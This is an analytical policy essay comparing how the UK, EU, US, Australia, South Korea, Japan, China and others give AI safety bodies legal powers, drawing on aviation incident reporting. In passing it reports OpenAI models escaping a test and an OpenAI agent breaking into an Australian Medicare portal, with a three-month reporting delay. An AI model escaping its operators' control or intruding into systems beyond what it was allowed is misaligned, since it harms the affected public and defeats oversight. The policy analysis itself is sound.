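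Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order.

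Unlike an export licence, this power could stop a model from running for Americans as well as foreigners. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. CAISI's findings could inform the decision through the commerce secretary, but the department would depend on other agencies to tell it which models to stop.

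## How other countries divide expertise and authority

Australia plans to link testing to enforcement more closely than the United States does. On 10 November 2026 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise developers. It would work alongside an institute that his government announced about a year earlier without that power. South Korean law already divides the work in a similar way. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and China requires companies to register AI services before the public can use them.

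### Australia's change of course

Two ministers, Ayres and Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in late 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they gave it the tasks of evaluating new AI capabilities, publishing research and advising on where laws needed updating. They also promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but mentioned no orders or fines. They probably wanted the institute to provide expertise to existing regulators rather than enforce the law itself, since Charlton expected it to work directly with them.

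At the time, the government saw no need for a general AI law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan, relies on existing legislation and adds targeted laws "where needed". The institute also started slowly. Writing for the ADM+S research centre in late July, Fraser (2026) said the institute's general manager had been appointed recently.

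By then the policy was changing. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that Albanese had promised national AI standards in law. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and he expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. Prominent parts of the plan covered the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian writers and artists whose work AI companies use. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the standards as a way to get AI investment "on Australia's terms".

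In September, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a consultation on AI training and large data centres with *Getting it right* (2026). According to Neely's summary in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models.

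The Australian government had already decided to legislate when it learned, in mid-September, that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites in June. The intrusion seems to have shifted the emphasis of the planned regulation from data centres to the safety of the models.

### What the rapid review recommended

The Albanese government commissioned a review of the incident and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats cooperation with developers as fundamental, because they know most about what their models can do. It recommends secondments between the government and AI companies. It also calls for the government to keep encouraging those companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give the country more leverage over them.

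Companies have a commercial incentive to build more capable models quickly, and the review argues that regulation should create an equally strong incentive for safety. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. The requirement would cover misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and cyber incidents that AI agents cause.

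Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two further recommendations that will be hard to reconcile. The first is that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use information that a company gives them about a cyber attack. The second is that the Attorney-General's Department consider new criminal penalties, including penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to avoid harm done by its model.

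A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep an incident quiet. Legal protection for those who report would help, but if it is too generous, a company could escape a deserved prosecution by reporting first. Drafters could let the government use a report to warn others and repair systems, but require prosecutors to gather their own evidence. This is hard when nearly all the evidence is on the developer's servers.

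The case for criminal law is that fines may not work. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The offence in the review would apply to the company, so it would not by itself make those people liable.

Much of the rest of the review concerns the government's own readiness. It found that Australia's procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious attacks but did not suit an intrusion that nobody had intended. Officials were unsure whether the event was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review recommends that agencies share information faster, replace old technology and use AI more in their defences, which would help whether or not Parliament creates a regulator.

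### The planned regulator

The regulator would enforce six duties on frontier AI companies, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, notify the government of incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents rapidly.

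In principle, this would give Australia several of the powers that British MPs found missing in the UK, including compulsory incident reports and a right for independent evaluators to access models. The security duty would begin during development, so it could apply to a model that a company uses only internally. However, Albanese does not appear to have announced a power to halt or withdraw a model, so a developer that refused to fix a dangerous one might face only a penalty.

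Nearly all the details are undecided. The Associated Press article *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Government documents define frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, so the law will need a more precise threshold.

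The government also has to set the size of the penalties. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) quotes Albanese's phrase "significant penalties", but he has not given a figure. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the legislation had no firm timetable and that ministers planned more consultation before drafting it. The target of early 2027 may therefore slip. When a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed rules, Albanese did not answer directly.

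The government also committed itself to less than it might seem, because several of the recommendations it accepted are only to "consider" or "explore" something. Albanese went further on incident reports, which he said would be mandatory, but officials are still studying criminal liability as an option. The next new legal duty to take effect is much narrower. From 10 December 2026, as Neely explains, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that significantly affect people.

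Australia will keep its existing institute alongside the new regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reported that the regulator would coordinate with the institute on technical oversight as well as monitoring compliance. The government has not said who will carry out the "independent" evaluations, though the obvious arrangement is for the institute to test models and the regulator to act on the results. If developers pay private firms to do the evaluations, the institute may have to check the firms' work. If the institute does them itself, it will need many more testers than a body that chooses its own projects.

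Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that a regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and that the country must therefore attract the computing power used for training. The review's recommendation on leverage follows the same reasoning. A company that trains models in Australia has staff and equipment there, which a regulator can reach much more easily than an office in San Francisco. But a government trying to attract data centres also has a reason to be lenient with their customers, and developers can avoid strict conditions on local training by training elsewhere.

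Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space". South Korea's AI law had by then been in force for more than nine months.

### South Korea: powers for the ministry, tests for the institute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the legal powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The country's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Article 12 of the Act lets the minister run such an institute to analyse risks, develop evaluation methods and research safety techniques, but gives the institute no authority over companies.

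Article 32 contains the main duty for frontier developers. If a system's training exceeds a set amount of computation, the developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. The developer must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the ministry the results. The implementing decree sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ calculations, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's lives and rights. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have no office there, so that the ministry has someone to hold responsible.

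When the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents and send officials into the company's premises. The EU AI Office has no such right of entry when it investigates a model. EU law expressly covers running tests on a model, but Article 40 does not, so a developer might dispute whether the ministry could make it open a model to the institute's testers. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

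The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would earn in about half a minute. A company can be fined only if it does not tell users that they are dealing with AI, does not appoint a representative, or ignores an order from the ministry. A developer that neglects its risk assessments therefore faces no fine unless it also ignores such an order.

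Enforcement has also started gently. When the law took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The same ministry promotes the Korean AI industry, so it has little reason to hurry. A government order could still matter to a company that wants to do business in Korea, whatever the fine for ignoring it, but a foreign developer with few Korean customers has much less to lose.

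### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Most of it concerns research, skills and the use of AI. It also created a headquarters in the cabinet, under the prime minister, to direct national policy. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no penalty for companies that do not.

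Article 16 of Japan's AI law comes closest to a supervisory power. It directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. The headquarters can also ask private companies for help with its work. A developer can refuse to cooperate without being fined, although companies in Japan take official requests seriously and a refusal could be embarrassing. One such request came in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve the safeguards on its Grok model after users had made sexualised images of real people.

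Other Japanese laws still apply to AI. A developer that mishandles personal data can face orders and penalties under the privacy law, and courts can award damages for copyright infringement. None of these laws gives an official the right to examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The Japanese AI Safety Institute coordinates work on AI safety across several ministries and public research bodies. In September 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies can use the guides to test their own models. The institute can discuss the results with them, but it tests a closed model only if the developer agrees.

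Japan's arrangement differs less from Britain's than one might expect given that Japan has a law, because the safety institutes in both countries rely on consent. Japan's statute adds a general duty to cooperate and gives the government a clear basis for investigating harm after it happens. But nobody can make a developer share a model before release, which is the gap that most worried the British MPs.

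### China: registration before release

China has much stronger powers over AI services and has had them for longer. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered with the CAC.

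The process lets the regulator stop a service before the public can use it. Article 19 of the Measures also requires providers to cooperate with inspections by explaining where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and by giving inspectors technical support. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can demand such a broad range of information from any developer.

The Chinese assessment has a pass mark, unlike a British evaluation. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

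The 31 risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and content that the Communist Party considers subversive. The standard contains much less about whether a model can break into a computer network or escape its operators' control. A 90% pass mark would also be a poor test for such dangers, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, while one good set of instructions for a biological weapon might cause a disaster. The power to block a service is therefore not evidence that China controls frontier risks better than other countries do.

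If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can apply the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Serious breaches of the personal information law carry fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised its maximum fine to 10 million yuan. Where no other law provides a penalty, the Measures let officials issue a warning and order a correction. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

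The Measures do not apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering. The UK has much the same gap.

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in safety research and presents itself as the country's counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It can exchange research with foreign scientists but cannot order a developer to do anything. Foreign institutes can therefore talk to Chinese experts more easily, without dealing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet censor, but an agreement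 with the association does not bind the CAC.

### Canada, Singapore, India and France

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute belongs to the federal industry department and works with the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation. It has no regulator to support. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister stop the use of a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

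In May 2024, Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, publishes voluntary guidance for AI developers, including a January 2026 framework for AI agents. Singapore has binding rules for particular uses of AI, such as a ban on deepfakes of election candidates, but these do not give the institute access to frontier models.

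India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. In an advisory of 1 March 2024, the ministry had told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after the industry protested. The ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, with the institute providing technical advice.

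France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It has no legal personality of its own. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it, and its members include the national cyber security agency and the research institute Inria. INESIA is a technical centre and cannot give orders to developers, but the European Commission can enforce the AI Act against any company that offers a frontier model in France, because France is in the EU.

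### The jurisdictions compared

Each row of the table shows the position at the date in its first column.

| Jurisdiction and date | Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Power to order or stop | Penalties | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, December 2026 | UK AISI | No statute | By consent | None | None | Nobody; a bill before Parliament may give ministers some powers |
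| EU, December 2026 | AI Office | AI Act; model rules enforceable since 2 August 2026 | On demand, under legal conditions | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| US, December 2026 | CAISI (now CAISSI); NSA for classified cyber tests | Voluntary agreements; executive order of June 2026; export-control law of 2018 | By consent | Export licences can cut off foreign users | Fines and prison under export law; separate civil penalties under state laws | Department of Commerce; state attorneys general for state laws |
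| Australia, November 2026 | AI Safety Institute; planned regulator | No AI statute; bill expected in 2027 | By consent; compulsory independent evaluation planned | None announced | Planned, amounts undecided | Nobody yet; the planned regulator |
| South Korea, January 2026 | AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Documents and premises on demand; no express right to test models | Can order a company to stop or correct a breach | Up to 30 million won; no fines for at least the first year | Ministry of Science and ICT |
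| Japan, September 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025 | By consent | None; guidance and advice only | None under the Act | Nobody; the cabinet headquarters coordinates policy |
| China, January 2026 | CAC; a separate association for safety research | Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023 | Assessment and registration before public launch; inspections | Can refuse registration or suspend a service | Depend on the law breached; up to 5% of turnover for personal data | CAC and other authorities |
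| Canada, January 2025 | AI Safety Institute | No AI statute; bill lapsed in January 2025 | By consent | None | None | Nobody |
| Singapore, January 2026 | AI Safety Institute | No general AI statute; voluntary frameworks | By consent | None over frontier models | None for frontier models | Nobody |
| India, November 2025 | AI Safety Institute | No AI statute; guidelines of November 2025 | By consent | None specific to frontier models | Only under existing general laws | Ministries and regulators, under existing laws |
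| France, August 2026 | INESIA | Government decision of January 2025; EU AI Act | By consent for INESIA; on demand for the Commission | None for INESIA; EU powers apply | As for the EU | European Commission |

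## Why governments chose different designs

In late 2023, British, American and European authorities were looking at the same models and much the same research, yet they gave their AI safety bodies very different powers. The reasons officials gave at the time are useful evidence, although governments seldom admit that they lack the votes or the courage to regulate. Five explanations account for most of the governments' choices, but each fails to explain at least one important country.

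### Speed

AI was improving too quickly in 2023 for a government to wait for legislation. New powers over companies normally need legislation, which can take years, but a minister can create an institute by announcing it and hiring people. A government in a hurry would therefore start with an institute that has no such powers.

Britain fits this account well. Ministers announced the original taskforce in April 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* mentions four months of building the first team before the launch that November. Turning the taskforce into a permanent institute took one sentence in a policy paper. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for AI models until August 2026. Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, and the bill lapsed in January 2025, while the institute the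 government had opened two months earlier survived. Even the EU took the quick route to create its AI Office, which the Commission set up by its own decision in January 2024, about half a year before the Act entered into force.

An agency that already has the authority to make rules does not have to wait for a legislature to act. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August that year, before Britain had an AI safety institute.

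Speed also explains a body's initial design better than why that design persists. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the following month. The UK has had three years to add powers but has not.

### Existing law

Governments tend to hand a new problem to whichever existing law or agency seems closest, rather than design an institution from nothing. The new body then inherits that agency's powers or lack of them.

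The EU already had a large body of product-safety law, under which manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices must meet common requirements before selling their products. In the recitals of the AI Act (the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the law), EU lawmakers place the Act within this system and argue that differing national rules would break up the single market. They also say that the Commission, rather than 27 national authorities, supervises general-purpose models to make the best use of expertise at EU level.

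In the United States, the Biden administration put its institute inside NIST, which writes voluntary standards, and the Trump administration left it there. The US Department of Commerce renamed the institute in a statement of 3 June 2025 and gave it the task of helping industry develop more such standards. The statement also listed the department's export-control bureau among the offices the renamed institute would work with. A year later the department used export controls, a power it already had, against Anthropic.

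Britain had no single AI law to extend. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes separate laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. None of these regulators is an obvious choice to hold powers over frontier models.

But this explanation leaves too little room for choice. The US government had agencies with enforcement powers but chose NIST. Product-safety law is also rather poorly suited to AI models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made them famous, and gave the Commission powers that look more like its powers in competition cases than a national inspector's powers over toys. I would not conclude from the timing that product law was the cause of those powers, but the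 older system certainly supplied a bill that was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared.

### Immature science

A binding rule has to specify what counts as compliance for a company. For dangerous models, this requires measuring the danger, which nobody can yet do reliably. A rule written now would therefore be arbitrary or soon out of date.

The British founders' main stated reason was that they first needed to understand what advanced systems can do. The UK government wrote in 2023 that this understanding would "then inform our regulatory framework". In *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Variengien and Martinet similarly warned that evaluations and safeguards that work today may not work tomorrow.

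The argument is good against rules that set a safety standard, but much weaker against rules on access and reporting. The American road safety regulator makes companies report crashes without first deciding how safe an automated car must be. Similarly, a law can make a developer hand over a model for testing, or report that its agent has broken into somebody's network, before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats both duties as separate from the question of how much risk is acceptable. Compulsory access might even help the science to mature by giving testers more experience.

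Legislators would still have to define an incident and decide which developers to cover. A vague definition could bring a regulator large numbers of trivial reports. But these are ordinary drafting problems, and California has already passed a law that deals with them.

Britain waited to legislate because the science was immature, but governments that wanted to act could evidently work around this. The EU wrote general duties into the AI Act, left much of the detail to a code of practice, and let the Commission adjust the computing threshold later. China went further and set pass marks.

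The British AI minister has since given a different reason for putting expertise first. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a fair argument for hiring testers before writing rules for them to apply, but the 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter the mills, so the precedent supports building expertise and powers together.

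### Bargaining position

Most leading developers are American, and they can choose where and when to offer their models. A country with no such developers may fear that a strict law will lead these companies to delay releasing their models there or not offer them at all. A country with a large market has less to fear, because the companies would lose more by staying out.

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a legal step could make Britain lose access to frontier models, and he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The Guardian reported that officials worried a new regulator might make UK AISI lose its early access to American tools.

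The reasoning fits in one line. Let $G$ be the benefit a government expects from new powers, $V$ the value of the access it already has, and $q$ the extra chance of losing that access if it legislates. The government should then legislate only if

$$G > qV$$

The EU has about 450 million people, so developers would be reluctant to abandon it, and $q$ is small. Britain has fewer than 70 million, and its $V$ is unusually high because UK AISI tests models that most governments see only on release day. If this is right, the success of voluntary testing has made British ministers more reluctant to replace it, though no minister has said so.

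Australia seems to contradict the formula, because its government has announced a regulator even though its market is less than half the size of Britain's and it has no leading developer. The formula can still explain this, since the Australian institute had barely started work and probably had little early access to lose. It can also explain South Korea, where the fines are too small to drive anyone away. However, the formula deserves some suspicion because it can be made to fit every case after the event.

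The United States is harder to explain on this account. Congress has passed no such law, although the account implies it should have passed the strictest one, because US developers cannot easily leave and $q$ is therefore close to zero. Bargaining position affects what a government can get from developers, but the government must also want it.

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both may be right, because Parliament can set those terms but cannot force anyone to sell in Britain.

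### Politics and industrial policy

Governments also choose designs that suit their beliefs, their voters and the industries they hope to attract. On this view, a safety body's powers would change when a new party takes office, ministers change their economic plans, or an incident alarms the public.

In the United States, a new government renamed the institute in 2025 and changed its priorities but not its powers. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission had survived because both parties supported it.

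On his first day back in office, Trump removed one real duty on AI developers by revoking President Biden's October 2023 order, which had required them to report safety test results for their most powerful models. But his administration's export controls on Anthropic would have been hard to predict from its dislike of regulation.

Economic goals have led politicians to argue both for and against binding rules on AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for developers of foundation models to regulate themselves, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral AI, but the final AI Act imposed binding duties. British ministers hoped in 2023 that a safety institute would make the country a global hub for research and speed up the adoption of AI. The Commons business committee now uses the same economic goal to argue for legislation. It estimates, drawing on OECD figures, that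 AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, and it argues that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

Incidents put pressure on governments to act but don't determine how they respond. By early October, American developers' AI agents had reportedly carried out cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Australia announced a regulator within two months of learning about its own case, while members of the US Congress had only proposed bills.

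### The AI bill Britain keeps promising

Labour first promised binding rules while in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said a Labour government would replace voluntary sharing of testing data with a statutory code. Companies would be legally required to share the data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party's manifesto then pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. In its first list of planned laws, in July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", wording that Jones (2026) found already more tentative in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

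The planned bill was narrow and would have required companies to give their models to the institute for testing. Ministers meant to publish it before Christmas 2024, but early in 2025 they postponed it until at least the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* also reported that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American technology firms.

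Kyle then postponed the bill for at least another year and widened it to include copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The wider scope probably made agreement harder, because a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries could now delay an unrelated testing rule. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill.

Ministers have sent mixed signals since. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework would always be enough. At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned building superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made the necessary training illegal. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law,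 because a developer that infringes copyright usually risks a lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. A limit on training in Britain also does not cover models that companies train in California.

Days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government proposed its AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on nations to unite behind human control of AI. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a domestic law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

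The change of government in Washington fits the dates of Britain's delay much better than the change in London, which should have produced the law. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, and the bill missed its Christmas deadline. The time needed to pass a law cannot explain a delay of more than two years by a government with a large majority. Immature science does not explain it either, because the original bill was about access, which needs no mature tests.

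Fear of losing access and investment is therefore the best explanation for the hesitation, and ministers have now more or less confirmed it. This fear does not explain why Labour made the promise, since Britain depended just as heavily on American developers in early 2024. Perhaps the risk seemed smaller under Biden, and a party in opposition did not have to bear it. The cyber amendment shows that the fear has limits. Ministers seem willing to seek powers over foreign developers when they can add those powers to a bill already before Parliament and present them as protection for hospitals and power stations.

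### Australia's change of course

The Australian government had decided to legislate before it knew of the OpenAI breach, although the Associated Press presented the planned regulator as a response to it. The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026) had reported the plan for an Office of AI in July. The decision most likely came from the government's plans for data centres and its wish to attract investment on its own terms.

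The OpenAI agent had taken information from a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long to report it. It was unclear whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. The three-month delay in reporting made compulsory incident reporting easy to defend.

Australia also had experience of regulating foreign technology companies. It has had an online safety commissioner since 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. This experience may have persuaded ministers that large companies would accept strict rules to stay in a fairly small market. However, it cannot explain the timing, because the commissioner already existed in 2025, when the same government chose an institute without powers.

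If bargaining position alone determined how cautious governments were, Australia would have been more cautious than Britain. Both cases can be explained only if ministers also consider the access to models they already have, which was substantial for the British government and probably slight for the Australian one. If so, Australian ministers should become more cautious as their institute gains early access to models. The bill they expect to introduce in 2027 will be the first chance to check this.

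## Whether legal powers help or harm access to models and information

British ministers worry that a law would make UK AISI lose its access to models. The main argument for a safety body without powers, on which their worry rests, is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them, and that what they share willingly is more valuable than anything a regulator could force them to disclose. On this argument, legal powers would leave a government knowing less about frontier models.

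This is plausible, since few companies want to give evidence to a body that might fine them. The idea is hard to test on AI developers, because the European Commission's power to demand access to a model is only four months old and the Commission has not used it. There is much more experience in aviation.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. But according to *ASRS*, NASA's history of its reporting system, United had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

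The FAA, which makes and enforces American aviation rules, opened a reporting programme in April 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA itself received the reports. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to collect them instead. NASA's system began operating in April 1976.

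A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a written report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the pilot as a receipt and deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for these reports and may not use them to punish anyone.

The FAA may still hear of the mistake from somebody else and find that the pilot broke a rule. But under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The mistake must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. The pilot must be able to prove, usually with NASA's receipt, that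 he or she sent the report within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early review. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, found that NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000. By 1997 the figure was about 32,000 (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997). The FAA had run an earlier scheme, which collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968. After about a year it revoked the immunity protecting those who reported, and so few reports followed that it abandoned the scheme.

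It is less clear how much of the increase came from the immunity. The FAA's failed programme of 1975 seems to have offered pilots a waiver too, so changing who received the reports may have mattered more. The pilots' organisations also began recommending the system to their members in 1976. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity from everyone involved in an incident to only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Reporting still kept growing for decades, though some of that growth must reflect more air traffic and greater awareness of the system.

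The protection also made enforcement harder. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. He also said that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports. The chairman of the congressional subcommittee replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to check with NASA in time. Many of the system's defenders in Eisenbraun's account represented pilots and air traffic controllers, who benefited from the immunity, so neither side was neutral.

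On balance, this evidence supports the first premise, that people report more to a body that will not punish them, but it gives much weaker support for having no regulator. According to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, pilots file reports "sometimes out of a pure concern for safety" and sometimes for the immunity. That immunity is valuable only because the FAA can suspend their licences, since NASA had no penalties of its own to waive. For frontier AI, the UK has a body similar to NASA in this respect, but no regulator with powers like the FAA's.

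Tougher enforcement can increase reporting. According to a column in the aviation magazine Flying, the airline pilots' union advised its members to report even the most minor deviations after the FAA began sending more warning letters. The columnist expected many trivial reports and a loss of trust, so the FAA may have received more reports without learning much more.

### A few companies and many pilots

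NASA can keep pilots who report safety problems anonymous because there are so many pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of them reported that a model had escaped from a test, a rival or an official could often guess which company it was from the date and the model's abilities.

AI companies also compete with each other, so a developer that explains how its safeguards failed may save its rivals months of work. A pilot who reports a mistake loses nothing when pilots at another airline learn from it. NASA warns that organisations running their own reporting schemes may suppress safety information that would put them "at a competitive disadvantage".

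Other people often see a pilot's mistake, so the pilot has a good reason to report it before they do. Bond said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. But a developer's failed test may take place entirely on its own servers, where no outsider can see it. The developer therefore risks less than the pilot by staying silent, whatever protection the government offers.

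The small number of companies helps cooperation in one respect. UK AISI deals with the same few developers at every major release, so each side has a reputation to protect, and trust is easier to build with five companies than with thousands.

The closest equivalent to a pilot is probably an engineer at an AI company. Engineers see mistakes as they happen, could stay anonymous among their colleagues, and may fear for their jobs if they speak up. A confidential channel for engineers would resemble aviation reporting more closely than an agreement between a company and an institute does. But engineers would mainly need protection from their employers, which a body without legal powers cannot provide.

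### What each kind of access lets a tester find

The second premise, that willing disclosure is worth more than compulsory disclosure, depends on what a tester needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, in which the tester can only query the model, is the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. Testers can find dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards by studying the model's answers and, where they can see it, its written reasoning, especially if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests.

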